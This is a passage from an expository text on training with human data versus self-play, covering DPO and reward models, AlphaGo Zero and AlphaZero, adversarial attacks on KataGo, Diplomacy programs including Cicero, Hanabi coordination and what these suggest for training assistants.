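If this explanation is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging a response is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tried to create this condition in two ways with the smaller model.

The first test used two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons and judged the results. Offline DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and online training after that added only 1.3 percentage points.

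They then made the judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary that the models could not see. Judging well now requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and after a round of online training it scored 0.352. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so improvement was still possible.

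Both results match the prediction, but both could have other explanations. A reward model without access to the reference may rank summaries badly, and online training on bad rankings would not help whichever theory is correct. With two-word summaries, many of the 25 samples were probably identical or nearly so, and the best and worst would then differ too little to provide much training signal.

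If the explanation is right, direct training should also catch up once there are enough comparisons to determine the right policy everywhere. It showed no sign of doing so on the Reddit data. When the researchers trained on different fractions of the dataset, online training kept a lead of roughly 10–12 points, larger than the 6 points in the main comparison, so even around 93,000 comparisons were apparently far too few. This is a reason for developers with limited human data to use it to train a good reward model. Swamy and colleagues expect an even larger advantage on tasks that need long-range planning, but they did not test this.

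### An explanation based on wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute the idea that a policy judges answers badly because it must also learn to generate them. They trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The directly trained policy could not generate any correct routes, but when used as a reward model it told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model.

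This is possible because DPO's implicit reward measures how much more likely an answer has become rather than how likely it is. DPO can separate correct answers from wrong ones by a margin m without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(m/β). With a margin of 1 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. A model that originally found a correct route once in a trillion attempts could then find one about once in 45 million, still too rarely to be useful for producing routes.

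Razin and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the directly trained policy's sensitivity to exact wording. They trained an ordinary reward model and a policy to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using four hand-written versions of each. Both learned these comparisons perfectly. On paraphrased answers, the reward model was still right every time, while the policy was right only about 2% of the time.

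An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. A policy's score depends on the probability of each token. Making "Yes" more likely can make "Sure" less likely, because the probabilities of all tokens at a position sum to one. In a simplified setting with one-token answers and fixed internal representations, training a policy on some tokens provably teaches it nothing about how to rank others.

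The pattern was less extreme with real preference data and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reward models did better than policies used as reward models on new answers of the kind seen in training and on paraphrases or translations. On mathematics and code, which were new to both, the policies did about as well or better.

The ROUGE-L result fits this explanation too, because ROUGE-L rewards exact words, which makes sensitivity to wording less of a handicap. If complexity is the problem, direct training needs many more human judgements, but if sensitivity to wording is the problem, a language model might supply some of the missing data by paraphrasing answers that people have already compared. Razin and colleagues did not train policies this way.

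### How much the reward model contributes by itself

Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of having a reward model from the effect of generating new answers. They used Anthropic's public comparisons, relabelled by a "gold" reward model that also judged the results. Their method, DP3O, trains a 2.8-billion-parameter policy offline, but replaces DPO's all-or-nothing labels with

target = α + (1 − α) × p

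where p is the probability that a separately trained reward model gives to the preferred answer. If p is 0.7 and α is 0.5, the policy's target is 0.85 instead of 1, so it learns that the preference was not clear-cut.

Offline DPO had an average win rate of 63.3% against the starting model's answers and the preferred answers in the dataset, compared with 68.0% for DP3O and 72.7% for three rounds of online DPO. Adding a reward model recovered about half the gap between offline and online DPO without any new answers. The remaining gap suggests that generating new answers also helps, even though no person judges them.

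The researchers also trained both kinds of model on randomly flipped labels. The directly trained policy memorised the labels, while the reward model could not. This supports the view that direct training is more flexible than it needs to be, and can fit noise in the data as well as real preferences.

The reward model has to be reasonably accurate, however, so careless labelling can cancel the benefit of needing less human data. With 30% of the labels flipped, online DPO still won more comparisons than offline DPO, 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, three rounds of online DPO won only 11.3%, compared with 37.6% for offline DPO, because each round trained on the reward model's mistakes.

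### When direct training does as well or better

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses whether RLHF or DPO should perform better under different limits on the networks. If the reward model can represent people's preferences but the policy network cannot represent the best policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better. If the reward model is the weaker part, as it might be when it is much smaller than the policy, DPO has the advantage.

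They also calculated how much data RLHF can save in an artificial task where the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the estimation errors are, apart from constants and smaller factors,

- DPO: at least d / n
- reward model: at most k log d / n

With d = 1,000 features, of which k = 5 matter, DPO needs about 29 times as many comparisons as the reward model to reach the same error. The reward model has this advantage only if its training limits the number of features it uses, and such training is hard to compute in general. A more practical method has an error of at most √(k log d / n) after n comparisons, which falls more slowly. In this example, its error is guaranteed to be lower than DPO's only up to about 29,000 comparisons.

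The advantage of a learned reward also depends on the length of training. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) compared offline DPO with RLHF on Anthropic's comparisons and found that DPO had the higher win rate while both policies were still close to the starting model. With more training, DPO's win rate peaked and then fell, even as the policy became better at predicting held-out human choices. RLHF kept improving throughout the range tested. DPO learns from real human labels, but only on a fixed set of answers, and the policy's own answers become less like these as training continues. A developer who wants only a small change in behaviour may therefore not need a reward model.

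The gap may also be smaller in larger models. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge computer code and tested them on choosing the best of several programs. Online RL beat DPO by 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters but by only 6.65 at 14 billion. Judging code differs from writing summaries, but this result is a reason not to assume that much larger models would show the same gap as small Pythia models.

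### Imitation, RL and new problems

Swamy and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to demonstrations, since SFT also fits a policy directly to data. They point to *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a 2025 paper in which Chu and colleagues found a similar advantage for RL in visual reasoning. If a model can learn from a reward how to handle variations of a task, people don't have to demonstrate each variation.

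SFT might generalise less well partly because of how it weights demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues write SFT as a special case of RL in which the reward for reproducing the demonstration is 1/π(y|x). If the model would write the demonstration once in 1,000 attempts, the reward for that attempt is 1,000. Compared with a fixed reward for a match, SFT therefore pushes the model much harder towards examples unlike anything it would write. The DFT method multiplies each token's loss by the model's probability for that token, to remove this imbalance and improve generalisation.

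Jiang and colleagues suggest training the model on its own answers to limit the decline in generalisation, and adding the SFT loss to RL when the model needs to memorise new knowledge. On this view, human demonstrations are most useful for teaching the model what it does not yet know.

RL does not always generalise better. In *Aletheia*, online training made no perceptible difference when models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were trained on easy problems and tested on harder ones. A well-chosen offline dataset may be enough in such cases. Imitation can also generalise widely, as it did with the advice-based demonstrations in *Teaching Claude Why*.

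## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: learning Go and chess without human games

In all the cases so far, people supplied demonstrations, comparisons or both. The company DeepMind built one program for the board game Go that began by copying human games and another that never saw any, so the two can be compared.

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board than the opponent. Chess programs had long relied on rules of thumb written by experts. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found similar rules that worked for Go, so programs had to learn from recorded games or by self-play.

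The first AlphaGo's policy network learned by behaviour cloning to predict experts' moves, then improved through RL in games against itself. A second network, the value network, learned to predict who would win those self-play games. During a match, a tree search looked ahead through the moves to which the policy network gave high probability and used the value network to evaluate the positions they led to. This program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

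Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which began by playing at random and learned only from its own games. It uses a single network in place of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks.

### One training cycle

The network takes in a position and produces a probability p for each of the 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass). It also produces a number v between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win), which estimates the result for the player to move.

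Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At every step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + k × p × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average estimate for the positions that the move has led to, N is the number of times the simulations have tried it, and k is a constant. The second part favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has not explored much. It shrinks as N grows, so the search increasingly chooses moves that have led to good positions. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages for all the moves that led there.

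The search then recommends each move with a probability proportional to its number of visits. Here π denotes these recommended probabilities, not the network's own policy. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search visits them 400, 1,100 and 100 times. Then π is 25%, 69% and 6%. The network rated the first move highest, but the simulations found a strong reply to it.

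The program plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. Every position in the game then receives a result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the network to predict the winner, and the second trains it to match the search's move probabilities. The last, a regularising term, adds a small penalty on large parameters θ to discourage overfitting. In the example, if the network estimated v = 0.2 and the player lost, the first term would be 1.44. The second term would be 1.10, and would fall to 0.78 if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly.

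In AlphaGo Zero, a new version of the network took over self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the best version so far. It then produced 25,000 games for the next round of training.

### Search as a demonstrator

The second term is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, except that the examples come from the search instead of a person. AlphaGo Zero therefore still learns by imitation, but it imitates a slightly better version of itself. David Wu, who wrote the Go program KataGo, describes the same loop in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The network learns to predict a stronger player, which is the same network with search added.

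Training on the search's moves avoids two weaknesses of human demonstrations. The examples improve during training, because the search gets better whenever the network does. The search also provides moves for the positions the learner itself reaches, as the expert does in DAgger, but requires only computing time.

The loop also needs information from outside the network, which the results of finished games provide. Without it, the loop could reinforce its own mistakes. An untrained network's estimates are worthless, but near the end of a game the search can reach final positions, which the rules score exactly. The network can therefore learn to evaluate late positions first and use those evaluations to judge earlier ones.

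Even after long training, AlphaGo Zero plays better with search than without it. In a tournament with five seconds per move, the final AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network playing without search had 3,055. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about three games in four.

### Results, and a test of human data

The first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained over several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0 under the same conditions as the match with Lee. AlphaGo Zero ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while its opponent used 48.

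After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. It later found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and eventually favoured some variations they had not known. It was surprisingly slow to learn ladders (chases that can run right across the board), which people learn early.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves in a database of amateur games, and gave it the same kind of search. The resulting player was better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours.

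The human-trained network was the weaker player, but it predicted 54.3% of the moves in professional games that neither network had trained on, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network. A larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, still predicted only 51.3%. Skill at predicting human moves is related to skill at choosing winning ones, but a network can become much better at choosing winning moves without catching up at prediction.

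Part of the difference may come from how well the networks judged positions. According to a table in the paper, the human-trained network was worse at predicting who won the professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.207 compared with 0.177, though the paper's text says the opposite. A search that relies on poor estimates of the winner will choose worse moves. The researchers had also reduced the weight of this prediction error in the loss to a hundredth when training on human games, to prevent overfitting.

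The test shows that self-play beat pure imitation of amateurs. The human-trained player did not go on to learn by self-play, so the test does not show that human games are a bad starting point. The closest evidence on whether they are is a match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but began with human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The larger AlphaGo Zero, trained on 29 million self-play games over 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. But Master also used hand-written features and other components from the older program, so human data may not explain its defeat.

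### AlphaZero's games and hours

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied AlphaZero, nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. They trained a separate network for each game but kept almost all the settings the same. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training and updated one network continuously, without waiting for a new version to beat the old one. It also dropped AlphaGo Zero's Go-specific use of rotated and reflected boards as extra data.

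| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after three days |
| Result over 100 games | 28 wins, 72 draws | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs built on decades of work by human experts. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo in less than two. It also discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings by itself and played them often during training.

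The short training times depended on a lot of hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games and another 64 to train the networks. Generating the chess games took 45,000 TPU-hours, or about five years on a single chip.

In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) summarise a fuller evaluation, for which DeepMind repeated the matches with more thinking time. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. Training this version to play Go took 13 days instead of 34 hours.

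AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with roughly 60 million for Stockfish. Its network made up for this by directing the search towards promising moves. The search method probably helped too, because it averages over many positions, so the network's errors tend to cancel out. Traditional chess programs assume the best reply at every step, so one badly misjudged position can decide the choice of move.

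### What took the place of human data

Both programs had the rules built in, so they could compute exactly which moves were legal, what position each move led to and when the game was over. This gave them a perfect simulator, since a simulated game of Go is the same as a real one. The search could try a move, look at the consequences and take it back. A kitchen robot can't undo dropping a piece of toast, and a simulated kitchen differs from a real one.

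The rules also determined the winner, so there was no reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. No comparable rules determine whether a summary or a piece of advice is good, which is the main obstacle to self-play in language models. The games had two players with opposite interests, so each copy of the policy could gain from any weakness in the other. This is no longer true in games with several players who can gain by cooperating.

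Some human knowledge remained in the design. The networks processed the board as a grid, and the researchers tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings to improve its play. But the researchers didn't tell either program what good moves look like.

Both programs needed far more experience than any person could have. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play 182,500 games. In its first three days, AlphaGo Zero played as many games as 27 such people would in 50 years, at a rate of about 19 games a second. Its longer run matched the total for 159 such people, and AlphaZero's chess training matched the total for 241.

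Comparing the number of games that people and programs play is a little unfair, because a Go professional also learns from teachers, books and the records of earlier players, and so benefits from millions of games that other people played. AlphaGo Zero had to rediscover this knowledge. Even so, a person would probably be competent after a few thousand games, when a program that started from random play would have barely begun to learn.

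### QZero: learning without search

Most later Go programs have kept the search. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, tested whether a program could learn from scratch without search in training. Their program, QZero, uses a form of Q-learning, as the policies in the 2018 Atari study did, so its network estimates the value of each move. It stores the positions from its games in a large memory and trains on random samples of them.

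The target for the value of move a in position s is

Q(s, a) = r − V(s′)

where r is the reward, which is zero until the game ends, and V(s′) is the value of the next position to the opponent, including a small bonus for varied play. The minus sign is there because whatever helps the opponent hurts the player who has just moved.

Each target depends on the network's own estimate for the next position. Because these estimates were random at the start, the network's outputs collapsed to the same value for every move in all three of the researchers' first attempts. The researchers then trained the network on the final results of games before switching to the formula, and this approach worked all three times. As in AlphaGo Zero, the program needed information from finished games before it could learn from its own estimates.

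QZero trained for five months on seven ordinary GPUs, one to play the games and six to train the network. The researchers spent much of the first two months adjusting its settings. It then played people on a website and settled at 5 dan, a strong amateur rank.

When Liu and Wang describe this as comparable to AlphaGo, they mean AlphaGo's network without search. They estimate QZero's Elo rating at 2,000 to 2,100, compared with about 2,200 for that network and 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's network. Top professionals are rated about 3,600 to 3,800, so QZero is far from superhuman. But it was still improving steadily when they tested it, and adding search during play would probably make it much stronger.

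The result suggests that a learner can do without a stronger demonstrator, at least up to a good amateur standard. It still needs the rules to run the games, block illegal moves and score the final position. But it no longer needs to try out moves in advance, which is often impossible outside games. It is unclear whether a fixed amount of computing is better used for search or for more learning, because QZero and AlphaGo Zero differed in too many other ways.

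### Weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

In self-play, a program meets only opponents that play much as it does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that an unfamiliar opponent can exploit this limitation. The target was KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. According to KataGo's training site, volunteers' computers have generated more than 95 million games in its current training run, which began in November 2020.

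The researchers trained an adversary, a program built solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. It played that version repeatedly, learned only from its own side of the games, and used KataGo's network during its search to predict KataGo's replies. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, and could still win when KataGo used 10 million.

Human amateurs can beat the adversary, but it defeats KataGo with a particular strategy. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late to save the stones. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

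Wu thinks the network has learned rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups of stones but fail for groups that loop back on themselves, which are rare in its training games. These groups can confuse people too, but a person usually understands the idea after a short explanation and a few examples.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already adopted the first, which starts some self-play games from hand-written positions containing such rings. The share of these games was 0.08% at first and later grew to a few tenths of a percent. In the second, the program and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a transformer trained from scratch by self-play.

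The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with only about 64 simulations per move, so all the programs below except the transformer were well above that level.

| Defence | New attack | Simulations per move by the defended program | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | a different trick, with no ring | 512 | 91% |
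| Added positions, May 2024 version | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | the same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, last adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The version of KataGo with added positions never lost to the original adversary, and the program that had trained for nine rounds was much harder to beat when it searched more. But a small change in the shape or position of the ring was often enough to defeat a program that had learned to handle earlier versions. The new adversaries also took less computing to train than the programs they beat. The one that won 81% of its games used less than 5% as much, and the one that won 42% used 26%.

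Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, since the transformer had the same weakness as the older type of network. A program whose opponent always shares its weaknesses is unlikely to explore positions that would expose them. However, all the programs in the study learned by self-play, so the weakness might instead be common to neural networks however they learn. Training on human games might not fix it, because these rings are probably rare in them too.

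Training against a varied population of opponents might find such weaknesses earlier, but the researchers did not test this. For now, the partial fix for KataGo depends on people, who choose positions the program would rarely reach by itself but don't show it which move to play. Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the problem unsolved, because there are too many combinations of shapes to cover with examples.

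## Diplomacy: where self-play without human data fails with human partners

Go and chess are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. Self-play suits such games unusually well, because a policy that plays perfectly against itself will not lose on average to anyone else. In games that reward cooperation, a policy can play perfectly with copies of itself but badly with people.

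### Equilibria in Go and on the road

Self-play aims for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can do an equilibrium policy more harm than its equilibrium opponent already does. If the game favours neither side, the policy therefore does not lose on average against any opponent. This guarantee goes back to a theorem John von Neumann published in 1928.

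It also makes no difference which equilibrium self-play finds. Let u(A, B) be the first player's average result when policy A plays policy B, and suppose that A₁ and B₁ form one equilibrium and A₂ and B₂ another. Then

u(A₁, B₁) ≥ u(A₂, B₁) ≥ u(A₂, B₂) ≥ u(A₁, B₂) ≥ u(A₁, B₁)

Each step holds because a player in equilibrium cannot gain by switching policies. For example, the first player would not gain by switching from A₁ to A₂ against B₁. The chain ends where it began, so all four results are equal, and A₁ does just as well against B₂ as against B₁. Programs for large games only approximate an equilibrium, so they can still have weaknesses such as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones.

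None of this holds when the players have to cooperate. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each driver scores 1 if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and 0 otherwise. If a learner training with a copy of itself happens to keep left 51% of the time, it earns an average of 0.51 by keeping left and 0.49 by keeping right, so training strengthens the habit until it always keeps left. Another learner that starts with a slight lean to the right ends up always keeping right. Both learners score 1 with copies of themselves but 0 with each other.

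More training would not help, since neither learner is making a mistake that self-play could reveal. A brief look at local traffic would show them which convention to follow. Real tasks involve many such choices, and if two learners each made ten two-way choices at random, the chance of their agreeing on all ten would be 1 in 1,024.

### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, each trying to control a majority of the map's 34 supply centres. Players reveal their orders at the same time, and a unit often needs another's support to advance, so players have to form alliances even though only one of them can win.

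In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA by self-play with no human data. They used the "no-press" version of the game, in which players cannot send messages and can signal their intentions only through their moves. As in AlphaZero, a search improves on the network's choices and the network learns from the result. But a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in a turn, so the network first proposes a few dozen candidates, and the search computes an approximate equilibrium among them. DORA also tries small changes to its best orders and adds any that do better to the candidates.

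The researchers first tested DORA on a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which is zero-sum like Go. Five of the game's top players, including the one ranked first on the site webDiplomacy, played 26 games against it. DORA's average score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. A program trained solely to beat DORA won 90.5% of their games, so DORA's play was still some way from an exact equilibrium.

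In the seven-player game, if nobody has won outright, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares. Three survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centres would score 59%, 33% and 8%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

The researchers put one copy of a program in a game with six copies of another. SearchBot, one of the strongest earlier programs, learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DipNet, which learned to imitate human play from a dataset of more than 150,000 games.

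| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each did poorly when playing among copies of the other. A difference in strength alone doesn't explain this, because the stronger agent should have scored above 14.3% among copies of the weaker one. A likely reason is that an order to support another unit works only if it matches that unit's order exactly. When two allies attack together, either one can advance while the other supports, but the attack fails if both expect to support.

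DORA may also have been undertrained in the larger game, which would explain part of its low score among SearchBots. Undertraining cannot explain the last two rows, where both programs were trained by the same method and differed only in their random starting point.

### Keeping self-play close to human play

To fix this, Bakhtin and colleagues also tried starting self-play from a policy that already imitated people. Their best version scored 36.3% among six SearchBots, but with more self-play the agent gradually replaced the human conventions with its own. After six times as much self-play, the score fell to 28.4%, even though the researchers had frozen the network that proposed orders during training games. When they let that network learn as well, the score after 100,000 updates was 20.5%, compared with 34.3% for the frozen version.

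Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore added a penalty that applies throughout training. Each player in self-play maximises

expected score − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

where π is the player's policy, τ is a fixed policy trained to imitate human games, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the same form as the KL penalty on language models, but it has a different job. In RLHF the penalty mainly guards against errors in the reward model. The rules of Diplomacy give the exact score, so here the penalty keeps the players' conventions human.

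As with the Reddit summaries, the best policy multiplies each action's probability under τ by exp(expected score / λ), provided the other players' behaviour is fixed. Suppose people choose one of two orders 90% of the time. If the orders are equally good, the policy also chooses the common one 90% of the time, so it keeps a human convention that doesn't lower its score. If the rarer order is better by 0.05, the policy chooses it 15% of the time with λ at 0.1, and 94% of the time with λ at 0.01.

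The program, Diplodocus, models players as differing in how closely they follow human habits, so it draws λ for each of them from a range of values. It uses a very small λ for its own moves, but it can still follow human conventions because doing so is usually the best response to players who follow them.

In games among programs, the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29%. A program that used the same network design and started from human imitation, but had no penalty, averaged 15%, and DORA averaged 13%.

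The researchers then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. The table gives average scores with one standard error, and Elo ranks among the 43 people and programs that played at least five games.

| Program | Use of human games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | penalty during self-play | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
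| Diplodocus-Low | penalty during self-play, weaker for some players | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | trained to do well against imitated humans | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | none | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

Fifty games per program are too few to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players or even than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

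### Cicero and negotiation in language

In the full game, players negotiate in private messages before each turn. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, which plays this version. Its human data came from 125,261 games on webDiplomacy. About 40,000 of these games included messages, 12.9 million in all.

Cicero plans its moves much as Diplodocus does, but it also uses other players' messages to predict what they will do. The plan then guides a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. To train this model, the researchers labelled each message in the training data with the moves it seemed to point to, and taught the model to write the message given those moves. During a game, Cicero gives the model its own planned moves and the moves it is trying to get the other player to make, and the model writes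 a message to match. Filters remove many of the messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or give away too much.

Experts rated 37% of the messages written this way as high quality, compared with 21% for a model that saw neither the plan nor the board. The program learned its wording only by imitating people. Self-play, with a penalty for departing from human behaviour, trained only its strategy. This training left out messages because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. Earlier negotiation programs trained by self-play had succeeded at their tasks, but in language people could not understand.

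Cicero played 40 games in an online league against people who had not been told it was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. No player wrote during a game that they suspected Cicero was a program. Turns lasted only five minutes, which probably helped hide its occasional contradictions. Cicero also did not consider how a message might affect a relationship later in the game.

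### Human data in StarCraft

A program can also need human data for a reason unrelated to cooperation. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained AlphaStar on 971,000 recordings of human games before RL. AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game, one against one, which made it zero-sum, so self-play alone could in principle have mastered it. Imitation alone made AlphaStar better than 84% of ranked players, and the final version was better than 99.8%.

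The researchers measured the effect of the human data in shorter training runs on a single map. Without human data, the program reached an Elo rating of 149, well below the 418 scored by the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. Imitation alone reached 936, and RL starting from imitation reached 1,020. Adding a penalty for departing from the imitated policy raised the rating to 1,400, and adding rewards for following strategies sampled from human games raised it to 1,540.

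The difficulty here is exploration. A program that fights with ground units will almost never find by chance the thousands of correct steps needed to build aircraft and use them well, and a clumsy attempt makes it lose. More computing or better exploration could in principle replace the recordings. In Diplomacy, a program could not work out its human partners' conventions with any amount of computing.

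### Hanabi and private conventions

Hanabi is a purely cooperative card game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers to play the cards in the right order. The highest score is 25.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 versions of a strong self-play program for the card game Hanabi. The versions averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when playing with one another. One version used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but another took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

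The researchers' remedy, other-play, shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player during training. A secret meaning for "red" then stops working, because the partner may see the same card as blue. They explain the idea with a game in which two strangers choose from ten levers, nine worth 1 point and one worth 0.9, and score only if they choose the same one. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, which earns 1 with itself but only about 0.11 on average with another agent trained separately by self-play. An agent trained by other-play chooses the 0.9 lever and earns 0.9 with any partner who reasons the same way.

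Other-play raised the average score of separately trained programs playing together from 2.52 to 15.32. In a small test, 20 members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an other-play program and 9.15 with a leading self-play program. Neither program had learned from human games. The self-play program had averaged 20.99 with versions of itself that differed only in their random starting point, so its success with similar programs did not carry over to people.

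People have conventions of their own. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) analysed 425 online Hanabi games and calculated how often each play should have failed if hints had only their literal meaning. The cards people played failed 5.3% of the time, 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. The card that looked safest from the literal hints would have failed 15.6% of the time. Some of the gap may come from partners choosing to hint at playable cards. These players also belonged to a community that publishes its conventions, so casual players probably rely on conventions less.

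### Training partners for people without human data

Other-play removes some arbitrary choices. Recent methods also train a program with many different partners or in many different situations, so that it learns to adapt instead of relying on one convention. Researchers often test these methods in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soups.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used self-play to train a group of partners in randomly generated kitchens, and kept early, middle and late versions so that the partners varied in skill. It then trained a new program to work with all of them in many kitchens. The new program also had to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating to some extent what the partner will do.

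In tests with 73 people in two kitchens, this program earned significantly more than five other methods, although four of those had trained in the same two kitchens and it had not. Participants also rated it the most adaptable. Varying both maps and partners during training seems to matter. In a simpler task where two players have to meet at the same goal, a program trained by self-play on varied maps did well with a familiar partner, but with a new partner on a new map it earned about half as much as the program trained with varied partners.

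In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) vary the situations by blocking off parts of the game during training, which exposes the program to many kinds of imperfect partner. They also report strong results with people.

These successes come from small, simple environments. In a kitchen, a wrong guess about which way a partner will walk wastes only a few seconds, and the partner's next step corrects it. A varied group of simulated partners can plausibly cover most of what a person might do there, but it is very unlikely to cover the conventions of a human language by chance.

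### Conventions in an assistant's work

An assistant's job is closer to Diplomacy than to Go, because what counts as helpful depends on what people expect. "Can you shorten this?" is a question about ability, but the user wants a shorter text with the same meaning. Two copies of a model could settle on a different reading and still work together perfectly. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a program trained from scratch by self-play, in a cooperative game with free communication, would almost certainly not end up using English. Training therefore needs some human data, whether ordinary text, demonstrations or comparisons.

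The analogy is strongest for learning from scratch, which is not how developers train assistants. A language model has already learned many human conventions in pretraining, so it is more like the Diplomacy program that started from human games. That program became less compatible with human-like players as self-play continued, and RL might similarly erode the conventions a language model has learned. This is an inference from games, since none of these experiments trained an assistant.

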